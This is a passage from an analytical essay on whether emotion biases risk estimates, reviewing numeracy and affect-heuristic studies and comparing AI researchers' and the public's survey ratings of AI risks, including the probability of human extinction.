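Experts may also disagree with each other more than beginners do. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked students and experienced reviewers what share of current research in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, had the potential for harmful misuse. The averages were nearly identical (48% for students and 46% for experts), but the experts' answers varied significantly more, ranging from 3% to 100%. Only 17 experts answered, and "potential" is vague even with the official definition they were given. Still, if experts had received regular feedback on such estimates, they would probably not have given answers at both extremes.

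### An event with no past cases

Human extinction is an unfamiliar hazard in almost every respect. It has never happened, so experts have no death toll to remember and no record to check their forecasts against. It is also extremely frightening, and if Sokołowska and Śleboda are right, strong feeling can bring back the inverse relation even when people know a subject well. Extinction is a single, clearly defined outcome, but it could happen in many ways, so estimating its probability is more like judging how risky something is overall than judging one specific consequence.

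We also learn little about which forecasts are right from surviving a few more years. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance over the next 75 years, another gives it 0.1%, and both think the risk is the same every year. If we start out thinking each forecaster is equally likely to be right, then after ten years without extinction we should still give the first a 49.7% chance of being right. And if a warning leads people to take precautions and no catastrophe follows, the warning may have been mistaken or it may have worked.

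Experts can still learn about parts of the problem. Anna got her 10% by multiplying the probabilities of three steps: someone builds the dangerous technology (50%), it escapes control (40%) and nobody regains control in time (50%). Engineers can make forecasts about the first step, such as what a system will be able to do next year, and check whether they were right. They can learn something about the second by testing how often weaker systems do things their developers didn't intend, though a stronger system might behave differently. The third is much harder to study in advance, at least in the cases that matter most.

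Breaking the question into parts doesn't remove bias from the answers. Wright and colleagues describe a study in which researchers calculated probabilities from people's separate estimates. The results were no better calibrated than the same people's direct guesses. Wright and colleagues also warn that this method magnifies any consistent error in the separate estimates. If fear raised each of Anna's three estimates by a fifth, to 60%, 48% and 60%, her answer would rise from 10% to about 17%.

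Even if Anna knew that her first two probabilities were exactly right, feeling could still strongly affect her third. If she could defend anything from 5% to 95% for that step, she could put the chance of extinction anywhere from 1% to 19%.

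## Does skill with numbers keep feeling out of probability judgments?

Anna can multiply three probabilities correctly even if fear has influenced her estimate of one of them. But people who work with probabilities every day may be better at noticing when one is implausible, and many of the experts who estimate the chance of catastrophe have years of mathematical training. Psychologists have studied a more ordinary version of this skill, called numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities.

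Researchers measure numeracy with short tests. In one item, people estimate how many times in 1,000 rolls a fair die will probably come up even. Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2018) tested 58 accountants in *The loss‐bet paradox*, and 85% gave the right answer (500), compared with 57% of a representative sample of Americans in an earlier survey. The Berlin Numeracy Test, which Skagerlund and colleagues used, is harder. One of its items describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. The choir includes 100 men, and 300 of the people outside it are men. People have to work out the chance that a randomly chosen man is in the choir, which is 100 out of 400, or 25%.

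Another item from the accountants' test shows how arithmetic could correct a judgment based on fear. In this example, one in 10,000 doctors in a region has the SARS virus, as do 20 in every 100 people in an at-risk group. A test comes back positive for 99% of infected people and 1% of uninfected people. A doctor and a member of the at-risk group both test positive. If a million such doctors were tested, there would be 99 true positives and 9,999 false ones, so the doctor's chance of being infected is only about 1%. The at-risk person's chance is about 96%, though the result might frighten them both equally.

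### Four studies of students

The best-known research on numeracy and feeling is *Numeracy and decision making* (2006), by the psychologist Ellen Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues. In the first three of its four studies, the more numerate people seem less influenced by feeling.

The first tested for framing effects. Students rated another student's exam performance on a seven-point scale after reading either that she got 74% of the questions right or that she got 26% wrong (Jarrett, 2006, *Reasons to do your maths homework*). The less numerate students tended to rate her higher when they read the percentage she got right. The more numerate students were less affected, presumably because they could easily convert 26% wrong into 74% right.

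The second study used Mr Jones, the patient from the experiments on forensic clinicians. One group read that, of every 100 similar patients, 10% would commit an act of violence, and the other group read that 10 would. According to *Numeracy and risk perception*, the slides for a talk by Peters, less numerate people who saw the percentage gave Mr Jones an average risk rating of 2.5. The averages were between 3.7 and 3.9 for less numerate people who read "10" and for more numerate people who read either version.

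The more numerate people gave consistent ratings, but they were not less alarmed. Whichever wording they read, they rated Mr Jones about as dangerous as the less numerate people did after reading the frequency, the version that supposedly calls up frightening images. Peters suggests that highly numerate people think of both formats whichever one they read. If so, numeracy may have allowed those who read the percentage to picture the ten violent patients it represented. The sample was small, at 46 people according to the published statistics.

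In the third study, which used the jelly bean choice, the less numerate students were more likely to pick the bowl with more red beans but worse odds. With the original odds and a one-dollar prize, that choice costs 3 cents on average.

In *Revisiting the links between numeracy and decision making* (2022), Zhu and Feldman repeated all four studies with 860 Americans. More numerate people again showed a weaker framing effect for the exam and were less attracted to the fuller bowl. The result for Mr Jones did not replicate when Zhu and Feldman divided people into high and low scorers, as the original study had, but it did when they used everyone's exact score. *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The effects were small. In the exam study, the difference numeracy made to the framing effect accounted for about 1% of the variation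 in ratings, so numeracy must have been a poor guide to whether the wording influenced a particular person.

Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters studied a task closer to estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Fifty-eight people, nearly all graduate students, read three simulated intelligence forecasts of a terrorist attack and judged how likely the attack was. Each forecast included a narrative, a worst case of 1,000 deaths and injuries, and a stated probability of 1%, 5% or 10%. The less numerate participants' judgments barely depended on the stated probability and depended more on their assessment of the narrative.

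This supports the idea that numeracy protects probability judgments from feeling, even among highly educated people. But a narrative can be persuasive without being frightening, so people who relied on it weren't necessarily relying on feeling. The forecasts also gave everyone a probability, so numerate readers could do better than others just by using it. We don't know what they would have done with an intelligence report that contained only the narrative.

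### The five-cent loss

The fourth study used a bet that Slovic, Finucane, Peters and MacGregor had tried in 2002. One group rated how attractive a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 was on a scale from 0 to 20, and gave it an average of 9.4. Another group rated the same bet, except that anyone who didn't win would lose 5 cents, and gave it an average of 14.9.

The second bet is worse. The first is worth $1.75 on average (7/36 of $9), and the second is worth about 4 cents less because of the chance of losing 5 cents. People who see both bets can tell this and prefer the one without the loss. The reversal happens only when each person sees just one bet.

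Slovic and his colleagues think people find it hard to know how they feel about $9 in isolation, but that it looks excellent next to a possible loss of 5 cents. When researchers asked how good or bad $9 was, people who had seen the bet without a loss felt roughly neutral about the $9, while those who had seen it with the 5-cent loss felt quite positive. A loss of 25 cents had less effect, which suggests that the loss didn't simply make the bet more exciting, since a larger loss should then have worked at least as well. A gain of 5 cents had about the same effect as the 5-cent loss.

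Highly numerate people found the worse bet substantially more attractive, while less numerate people rated the two about equally, according to a blog post from the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values influence beliefs about risk. Peters and colleagues concluded that numerate people tend to draw stronger or more precise feelings from numbers and comparisons between them, which usually helps but can sometimes lead to worse decisions. Zhu and Feldman found the same pattern.

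Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. The accountants whom Peters, Fennema and Tiede tested had worked for an average of 32.5 years and scored 11.2 out of 14 on numeracy. Those who saw the bet without a loss rated it 7.4 on average, and those who saw the 5-cent loss rated it 10.5. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but 80 members of the Society of Actuaries also valued the bet more highly when it included the loss. Among the actuaries, margin notes about the numbers were more common on forms that mentioned the loss (27% against 10%), and only those who had seen no loss asked what the bet would cost to play. They may have been looking for something to compare the $9 with.

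Peters, Fennema and Tiede then tried to find out what numerate people were doing differently, using about 600 people recruited online. Making the $9 or the 5¢ more prominent did not produce the effect in less numerate people, so noticing the numbers was not enough. Asking "How much bigger is the $9 win than the 5¢ loss?" raised ratings among both more and less numerate people. This suggests that less numerate people could make the comparison but usually didn't think to. In another study, people first imagined what they would do with the $9, which should have given them something more sensible to compare it with. Highly numerate people still preferred the worse bet.

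In these results, the calculation seems to come first and to produce the feeling, which doesn't fit well with the usual picture of analysis and feeling as rivals. It is less certain that the feeling then raises the rating. "How good or bad is $9?" is close to a request for an opinion of the bet, and someone who has noticed that $9 is 180 times 5 cents could give a high answer to both questions without feeling much. Whether or not feeling raised the ratings, people made the error because they did more with the numbers.

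Peters, Fennema and Tiede suspected that highly numerate people would be more prone to other errors that involve comparing numbers, and some later findings fit this. In *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019) repeated a famous set of problems in which people's choices between gambles depart from standard theories of rational choice. They found these departures more common among people with greater numerical ability. In *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* (2024), people chose between a certain and a risky deal that would affect jobs. When the question was about jobs gained, 67% chose the certain deal, and when it was about jobs lost, 59% chose the risky one. More numerate people were more likely to make the majority's choice in both cases, so the wording affected them more.

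The task here differs from the one in the exam study, which may be why the results seem to conflict. The two descriptions of a student's score are equivalent, and a single subtraction converts one into the other. There is no equally simple way to decide how much risk to accept to save jobs. Someone who compares each outcome with the present may feel the gains and losses more distinctly. This is speculative, but it would also explain why framing affected the accountants in the study by Reyna and her colleagues.

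### Choosing as if a small chance were a large one

Feeling may affect how people use a probability even when they know exactly what it is. Peters, Fennema and Tiede cite two studies that suggest numeracy can strengthen or weaken this effect, depending on where the feeling comes from. Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero (2014) found that highly numerate people draw more feeling from the numbers themselves and use it in their judgments. Traczyk and Fulawka (2016) found that less numerate people are more susceptible to incidental affect, such as a passing mood.

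Economists and psychologists often describe such influences with a probability weighting function, which converts the probability someone has been told into the weight it appears to have in her choices. One of the most widely used comes from Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^g)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and g is a number that researchers estimate from a person's choices. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The smaller g is, the less the weight changes as the probability changes.

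For a 1% chance, p is 0.01. Its natural logarithm is −4.61, or 4.61 without the minus sign. If g is 0.5, we take the square root of 4.61, which is 2.15, and exp(−2.15) is about 0.12. If g is 0.8, 4.61 to the power of 0.8 is 3.39, and exp(−3.39) is about 0.03.

| Stated probability | Weight if g = 0.8 | Weight if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.034 | 0.117 |
| 2% | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| 37% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
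| 99% | 0.975 | 0.905 |

Suppose two people each face a 1% chance of losing $1,000, which is an average loss of $10. If every dollar matters equally to them, the person with g = 0.8 would pay up to about $34 for insurance and the person with g = 0.5 up to about $117. Doubling the risk to 2% would raise the second person's maximum by only about 18%, proportionally less than the first person's.

Yet both people would say the loss had a 1% chance if we asked them, because they have just been told so. The weights describe their choices, not their stated beliefs. Someone as frightened as the nervous flyer who takes the train may make choices that imply a weight of 0.12 and still have exactly the right credence. People surveyed about the probability of extinction are asked for p, so if someone answers 12%, we can't conclude that she really believes 1% and has weighted it emotionally.

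If g fell to zero, every probability between 0 and 1 would have the same weight, about 0.37. People sometimes come close to this when the outcomes upset them. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues asked Belgian students how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as insomnia or hallucinations. The students then chose between medicines with different chances of side effects, and between matching gambles for money. Someone who would pay €40 to avoid insomnia might face a 10% chance of insomnia in one problem and a 10% chance of losing €40 in another.

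Earlier studies had consistently found that people picked the option with the worse average outcome more often when choosing about the medicines than about the money. Many seemed to avoid whichever side effect upset them most, however unlikely it was. One possible reason is that strong feeling uses up the mental capacity needed to combine probabilities with outcomes. To test this, Philips and colleagues asked some students to choose as fast as possible. If a lack of capacity was the problem, hurrying should have widened the gap between the two kinds of choice. It didn't, and on some measures the gap narrowed slightly.

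This counts against the idea that mathematical skill protects people. Greater skill would help if students ignored the probabilities because they couldn't combine them with the outcomes, but it might not help if they could have used the probabilities and didn't. The study didn't test this directly, because its conclusion rests on time pressure and not on a comparison of more and less numerate students.

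### Resisting the first answer

Abilities other than numeracy might also matter. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people resist a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. Many people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

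In a second study, Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 Swedish students this test, the Berlin Numeracy Test and several others. The students also rated the risks and benefits of the 64 activities from the first study. Nearly every student tended to rate riskier activities as less beneficial. The average correlation was −0.54, but individual correlations ranged from −0.04 to −0.86.

Students who did better on numeracy, cognitive reflection or general intelligence tended to show a weaker inverse relation (correlations between 0.4 and 0.5). Once Skagerlund and colleagues took intelligence into account, numeracy no longer made a difference, but cognitive reflection still did, with a correlation of 0.32. The ability to question a first impression may therefore matter more than the ability to calculate. However, the result was only just significant, the researchers had run many tests on a small group,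 and they advised caution themselves.

In Sleboda and Lagerkvist's much larger Swedish survey, by contrast, the inverse relation appeared among people who enjoy effortful thinking. For vaccination, for example, the correlation between benefit and harm to humans was −0.60 among them and 0.34 among people who don't enjoy it. One difference is that this survey measured whether people like thinking hard, not how well they do it.

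The two studies also calculated different correlations. Skagerlund and colleagues compared each student's ratings across many activities. Sleboda and Lagerkvist compared different people's ratings of each technology, so a habit among some people of giving high answers to everything would create a positive correlation. If one person ticks 9 for both harm and benefit and another ticks 5 for both, their ratings rise together even if neither believes that riskier technologies are more beneficial. The people who disliked effortful thinking might have answered this way, since they had to complete a 16-item questionnaire for each of five technologies. On the 11-point scale, this group's average ratings for the harm and the benefit of gene technology in plant breeding were both 7.04.

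That would explain the positive correlation but not the strong inverse relation in the other group. Sleboda and Lagerkvist found that people who enjoyed thinking still separated harms from benefits when their attitude to a technology was neutral, which a general liking or dislike would not easily explain. The two studies don't show that people with better reasoning skills rely less on feeling.

### Can numerate people reason themselves into error?

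The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues have made the stronger claim that numerate people use their skill to defend what their political group believes. Sleboda and Lagerkvist describe an experiment in which Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic gave people the results of an invented study. Some people were told the study tested whether a skin treatment worked, while others were told the same numbers were about a ban on carrying concealed weapons in public.

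More numerate people were more likely to interpret the numbers about the skin treatment correctly, whatever their politics. When the numbers were about guns, more numerate people disagreed more along political lines, and their accuracy fell. An earlier study by Kahan and collaborators found that more numerate people were also more divided over the risks of climate change and nuclear power.

An example with made-up numbers shows how skill could have this effect. Suppose crime fell in 200 of the 300 cities that banned concealed weapons, and in 80 of the 100 that didn't. Anyone who looks only at the largest number will think the ban worked. But crime fell in 67% of the cities with a ban and 80% of those without one, so the data don't support that conclusion. A numerate opponent of the ban dislikes the first impression and works out the percentages, while a numerate supporter is happy with it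 and never checks. If the percentages had favoured the ban and the first impression hadn't, the supporter would have checked instead. Less numerate people on both sides would make the same mistake, so they would disagree less.

Kahan and colleagues call this identity-protective cognition, meaning that people avoid conclusions that would set them apart from their group. However, people with different political beliefs also have different background knowledge. Someone who has read several good studies in favour of a ban has reason to doubt a table that seems to show the opposite, and if she is numerate, she may be better at finding something wrong with it. This doesn't fully excuse her if the question is only what the table shows, but it means a political split among numerate people isn't necessarily due to loyalty or feeling.

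Other evidence makes the political explanation less certain. Sleboda and Lagerkvist found much the same pattern of sharper opinions about pesticides and food additives, which they considered less controversial, as about vaccines and gene technology. They suggest that people who think more may become more divided for reasons besides politics. They also cite Schuldt and Pearson, who found that opinions about the risks of climate change were less split along political lines among American racial and ethnic minorities than among white Americans. So one experiment about gun laws is not enough to show that numerate people are generally more partisan in their reasoning.

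The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that skill with numbers helps people only if they use it, and that they may use it selectively. Experts could do this too. An engineer who likes nuclear power might look for a mistake whenever a calculation gives a high chance of an accident but accept a low result without checking it. Her estimates would then be too low on average, even though every calculation she checked would be correct.

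### Mathematically trained experts

There is fairly good evidence that numeracy makes people less sensitive to how a number is presented. Peters, in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*, reviews research suggesting that less numerate people rely more on emotions, moods and trust. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* describes statistical numeracy as one of the strongest general predictors of good judgment. So a statistician should be better than most people at seeing that a 1% risk and a 1 in 100 risk are the same.

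Predicting how two experts will differ is much harder. Most of the studies compared people who could answer school-level questions with people who struggled with them. Nearly all researchers in a mathematical field would be in the first group, so the tests can't distinguish between them. A physicist may be much better at mathematics than a biologist, but both know that a die comes up even half the time.

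Most importantly, nearly all these experiments supplied the relevant numbers. People knew that the patient had a 10% chance of becoming violent, or that the bet would pay off 7 times in 36, so numerate people could improve their judgments by paying attention to these numbers. A forecaster of human extinction has to produce the number herself, often from arguments and analogies that resemble the narratives in the terrorism study more than the percentages.

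Skill with numbers can help a forecaster make her estimates consistent, but feeling may still affect which estimate she changes. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction every year and a 10% chance over the next 75 years. These can't both be right, because a risk of 1% a year amounts to about 53% over 75 years. If she is numerate, she should notice this. But she could fix it by raising the second estimate to 53% or by lowering the first to about 0.14% a year, and she can't choose between them by mathematics alone. She may find the higher risk more plausible if she is frightened, or the lower one if she is fond of the technology.

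The five-cent bet suggests that mathematical training could also make an expert more emotional about her estimate. Many people would find a 0.1% chance of extinction too small to feel anything about. Someone used to multiplying would notice that 0.1% of 8 billion people is 8 million, and might be horrified. Her horror would result from her first estimate, so it could not have influenced it, but it might influence her answer if someone asked her again a year later.

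## Do AI researchers show less affect than the public when they rate AI?

Few studies have asked researchers and the public the same questions about AI. In the most detailed comparison, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 119 academics who work on AI and 1,100 members of the German public (*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, 2025). A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026.

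A panel company recruited the public sample to resemble the German population and paid each person about one euro. To find experts, the researchers emailed about 450 people, including their own contacts and recent authors in the field, and asked them to pass the invitation on. They defined "expert" fairly loosely. Of the 119 people in the expert sample, 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, and the other 62 chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge". Half had worked on AI for five years or less.

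Each participant read 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The list ranged from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. They also rated the risk to society, but the analysis excluded those ratings because they correlated so closely with the ratings of personal risk.

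Each rating used a six-point scale with no middle option. The researchers converted the six options to −100%, −60%, −20%, +20%, +60% and +100%.

On average, the experts rated the developments as less risky than the public did (19.3% against 34.7%) and more useful (15.3% against −5.2%). The experts' average overall rating was slightly negative (−4.0%), but less so than the public's (−19.7%). The case for saying that experts rely less on feeling comes from how the ratings relate to one another, not from these differences in average level.

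### A weaker link between risk and benefit

In both groups, people who thought AI riskier tended to think it less useful. This inverse relation was much weaker among the experts, with a correlation of −0.295, compared with −0.639 among the public.

Fisher's transformation can test whether chance could explain this gap. It converts a correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose random error depends only on the sample size. The published correlations of −0.295 and −0.639 become −0.304 and −0.756, a difference of 0.452. The standard error of that difference is √(1/116 + 1/1097), or about 0.098. The difference is therefore about 4.6 standard errors, and researchers usually count anything above two as significant, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

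Risk also mattered less to the experts' overall opinion of AI. Brauner and colleagues estimated how far people's overall ratings depended on their risk and benefit ratings. Among members of the public who found AI equally useful, those who rated its risk 10 points higher tended to rate its overall value 3.6 points lower. Among experts, the difference was 2.0 points (the weights were −0.361 and −0.195). The statistical model used to compare the groups allowed for a constant difference between them but not for different weights, so it couldn't test this directly. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the weights differ by about 2.5 standard errors, so this difference is probably real too.

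These results come from averaging each person's 15 ratings, so they describe differences between people. An analysis in an appendix instead averages the ratings of each scenario to test whether scenarios rated riskier were also rated less useful.

| What the researchers compared | Measure | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Correlation of risk with benefit | −0.295 | −0.639 |
| People | Weight of risk in overall value | −0.195 | −0.361 |
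| Scenarios | Correlation of risk with benefit | −0.534 | −0.524 |
| Scenarios | Weight of risk in overall value | −0.483 | −0.504 |

The gap between experts and the public disappears across scenarios. Experts rated the developments they considered risky as less useful about as consistently as the public did. The same answers can therefore make experts look much less prone to the inverse relation between risk and usefulness, or no less prone to it, depending on what we average.

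### Neither average shows how one person judges

The affect heuristic is a claim about how one person rates one thing. If every expert rated entirely by gut feeling, each would call the scenarios she liked safe and useful, and the ones she disliked dangerous and useless. But if the experts all liked about half of their scenarios, their personal averages would be almost the same, and the correlation across experts could be close to zero. We can therefore conclude from the −0.295 that experts differ less than the public in their overall enthusiasm or hostility towards AI, but not how an expert arrives at a rating.

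The averages for scenarios reflect views that a group shares, a weakness that Skagerlund and colleagues pointed out in their Swedish data. People don't need a feeling to see that "improves our health" is more useful and less risky than "decides about our death".

If an overall feeling about AI were the only thing connecting people's risk and benefit ratings, the correlation between those ratings should equal the feeling's correlation with risk multiplied by its correlation with benefit. The survey's closest measure of feeling is the rating from negative to positive. For the experts, this rating's correlations with risk and benefit were −0.418 and 0.712, which multiply to −0.298. For the public, they were −0.749 and 0.869, which multiply to −0.651. Both products almost exactly match the published correlations between risk and benefit.

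So the experts' ratings are connected in the same way as the public's, only more loosely. We would expect this if both groups used the affect heuristic and the experts used it less. But it doesn't prove that either group used the heuristic, because people may have formed their overall rating last, as the toxicologists may have done.

### Other reasons for a weaker link

People who dislike AI seldom make a career of it, so the expert sample probably contains few people who see great risk and no benefit. Leaving such people out weakens the correlation between risk and benefit even if nobody else's views change. If we removed the roughly one quarter of the German public with the lowest opinion of AI, the rest would have about the same average opinion as the experts. Assuming the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the correlation would weaken from −0.64 to about −0.48, nearly halfway to the experts'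 figure. Self-selection could therefore account for much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

Noise also weakens correlations, and the experts' averages may have been noisier. Suppose the true correlation is −0.70 in both groups. If stable opinions account for 90% of the variation in the public's averages, and careless or arbitrary answers for the rest, the observed correlation will be −0.63. If stable opinions account for only 42% of the variation in the experts' averages, theirs will be −0.29. These percentages are invented, and the second is low. But people who broadly agree about AI differ less in their real opinions, so the same amount of noise makes up a larger share of the variation in their averages. The researchers published their data, so anyone could test this explanation by checking how well each person's ratings of half their scenarios predict their ratings of the other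 half.

However, a low figure for the experts wouldn't fully explain the gap away. If experts judged each scenario on its merits, no general attitude to AI would run through all their answers, so their personal averages would contain little besides noise. In that case, saying that the experts' averages are noisier would be the same as saying that an overall feeling influences their answers less.

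Chance differences in which scenarios people rated are easier to dismiss as an explanation for the gap between the groups. Someone who got 15 grim scenarios would have a higher average risk rating and a lower average benefit rating than someone who got 15 pleasant ones. This pushes the correlation between people towards the correlation between scenarios, which was about −0.53 in both groups. It would therefore have made the experts' correlation look stronger and the public's look weaker, so removing it would widen the gap.

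The two groups also answered in different languages, the public in German and the experts in English. Since 77 of the 119 experts were in Germany, many were probably reading a second language, in which a word like "destroys" may have less emotional force. Even a careful translation can change how extreme an answer seems. The experts were also younger than the public (median age 36.5, compared with 51) and more often men (78%, compared with 48%). Rowe and Wright objected to this kind of mismatch in the older studies.

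Brauner and colleagues say that affect shapes how both experts and the public judge technology. They suggest that familiarity makes experts less sensitive to risk, but they also say that reactions to brief imaginary scenarios are closer to affective evaluations than to careful weighing of outcomes. Their completion times support this. The median expert took 9.5 minutes and the median member of the public 9.8, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings. The Australian students whose inverse relation grew stronger under time pressure had 5.2 seconds per item. Neither the academics nor the German public were under time pressure, but at that speed neither group can have done much analysis.

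### Ratings of the end of humanity

Among the developments that the public thought more likely than the experts did, the gap was widest for the statement that AI "destroys humanity" within ten years. The experts' average likelihood rating was −76.0% and the public's was −19.8%.

These percentages are average answers on a six-option scale, not probabilities. The experts' average falls between the two lowest options, and the public's is almost exactly the third, just on the "will not happen" side of the middle. The scale had no neutral answer, so someone who chose the third option may have meant 40%, 5%, or that she had no idea. The question covered only the next ten years, so a researcher who expected AI to kill everyone in 2060 could consistently have chosen the lowest option. Because each person saw only 15 of the 71 statements, the experts' figure comes from about 25 people.

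Dread is a doubtful explanation for the public's higher rating, given people's other answers about the same statement. When asked whether the destruction of humanity would be positive or negative, the public gave it an average of −43.4%, about the same as "leads to personal loneliness" (−43.5%), while the experts gave it −80.8%. The paper's discussion describes the public as more negative about this scenario, but the table of ratings shows the opposite. If fear strongly influenced the public's answers, we would expect the end of the human race to score near the bottom of the scale. More likely, some people clicked through quickly, didn't take the statement seriously, or rated AI in general. Rating AI in general would also have made the public's answers more consistent with each other, and so strengthened their inverse relation.

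The experts' risk ratings are odd in a different way.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0% | −19.8% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2% | 18.1% | 43.9% | 57.2% |
| decides on medical treatments | 47.4% | 29.7% | 12.8% | 45.9% |
| prefers certain groups of people | 66.7% | 13.0% | 62.3% | 38.2% |
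| independently writes news | 81.0% | 55.5% | 70.2% | 50.3% |
| is misused by criminals | 90.5% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 68.4% |

On average, the experts rated AI writing the news as a much greater personal risk than AI destroying humanity. They surely thought the destruction of humanity would be worse for them, so they probably rated its risk low because they didn't expect it to happen. If so, they took "risk" to mean something like probability times harm, at least for this statement. They can't have done this generally, because likelihood and risk were almost unrelated across the 71 scenarios. But if an expert changed her meaning of "risk" from one statement to the next, her ratings of risk and benefit would be less closely related, for a reason unrelated to how much feeling influenced her.

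The last three rows also count against the idea that experts are simply fond of AI, because experts rated bias, automated news and criminal misuse as riskier than the public did. As with radon and the health effects of nanoparticles, knowledge explains this better than fondness does. Researchers had already seen all three happen with AI systems, but they had no such record of people losing control of AI or of AI destroying humanity.

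### Excitement is also a feeling

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more directly about feelings. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports its survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts from the second half of 2024. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 conferences, whose subjects included business, policy and ethics as well as research. The expert results represent only the experts who replied.

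| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Very worried about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very worried about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very worried about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

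The experts were much more positive about AI than the public, but there is little sign that they were less emotional. In the first two rows combined, 62% of each group leaned towards either excitement or concern. Experts who leaned one way were mostly excited, while members of the public who did were mostly concerned. If excitement can lower a risk estimate as fear can raise one, there is as much reason to doubt the experts' estimates as the public's. However, the question doesn't measure how strong anyone's feelings were, and someone who is excited about AI because she has good evidence that it will cure diseases hasn't made a mistake.

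Some of the experts' optimism about their own lives may also be accurate. Three quarters of them expected to benefit personally, and people who build a technology in high demand often do. The academics' answers in the German survey may be accurate too, because it asked about risk "for yourself personally". They gave a lower risk rating than the public to the statement that AI threatens their professional future (−13.3% against 15.1%), and an AI researcher may well have had less to fear for her career than the average German worker.

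Expertise less easily explains the difference between men and women. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The gap in the public was much smaller, at 22% and 12%. Women may have been more likely to work on the ethics of AI than on building it, which would give them different knowledge as well as different feelings. Experts' views also differed by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Toxicologists divided along similar lines, and the surveys of both groups could not separate feeling from knowledge or self-interest.

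The public's mood about AI has hardly changed since 2024. In June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) in *ICYMI*. That survey, described in full in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), had no expert sample. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still used the 2024 answers to compare experts with the public, as Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently*.

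A smaller survey from 2025 found more negative views among AI practitioners. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Among practitioners, 46% thought AI's present impact on society was negative and 51% expected its future impact to be negative, compared with 83% and 77% of the public. The researchers recruited through university email lists, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey answers, and 30% of the public sample worked in technology outside AI, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, the results suggest that people who work on AI don't necessarily think it benefits society.

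Experts are sometimes more worried than the public. In Imagining the Digital Future's *comparing general public views with expert opinions*, 70% of technology experts expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on wealth inequality, compared with 37% of the public. Experts were also more pessimistic about privacy (79% against 66%) and elections (67% against 51%), but less pessimistic about jobs (43% against 55%). The public seems more worried about the largest dangers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions a comparison in which American voters thought society-wide risks were both more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

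Here too, the level of a rating is a poor guide to feeling. If a low rating showed detachment, experts would be detached about jobs and emotional about inequality, and the public would be the reverse.

The existing German ratings could provide better evidence. Anyone could calculate the correlation between risk and benefit across each person's 15 scenarios, then compare the experts' average correlation with the public's. A single person's correlation would be very imprecise, but the average of 119 would not be. This comparison would be the closest counterpart to the toxicology results, and it would avoid the problem of experts having similar overall opinions of AI. Knowledge could still explain some of the result, since a well-informed person may have good reasons to think that the riskiest uses of AI are also the least useful.

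Testing causation would take a reading experiment like the one on nuclear power. AI researchers could rate the risk of, say, an automated laboratory before and after reading a passage about the diseases it might cure, with no mention of safety.

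## What do machine learning researchers' extinction figures reveal about feeling?

The German academics who doubted that AI would destroy humanity within ten years chose from six options, so nobody can convert their answers into probabilities. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks machine learning researchers for probabilities directly. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and published the 2024 results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

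For that round, the team invited people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It sent 19,874 invitations in December 2024, and 2,052 people (about 10%) replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 responses.

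The main question was how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Some researchers got one of two variants instead. Across all three versions, 1,489 researchers answered and the mean was 18.2%. About half (51%) gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

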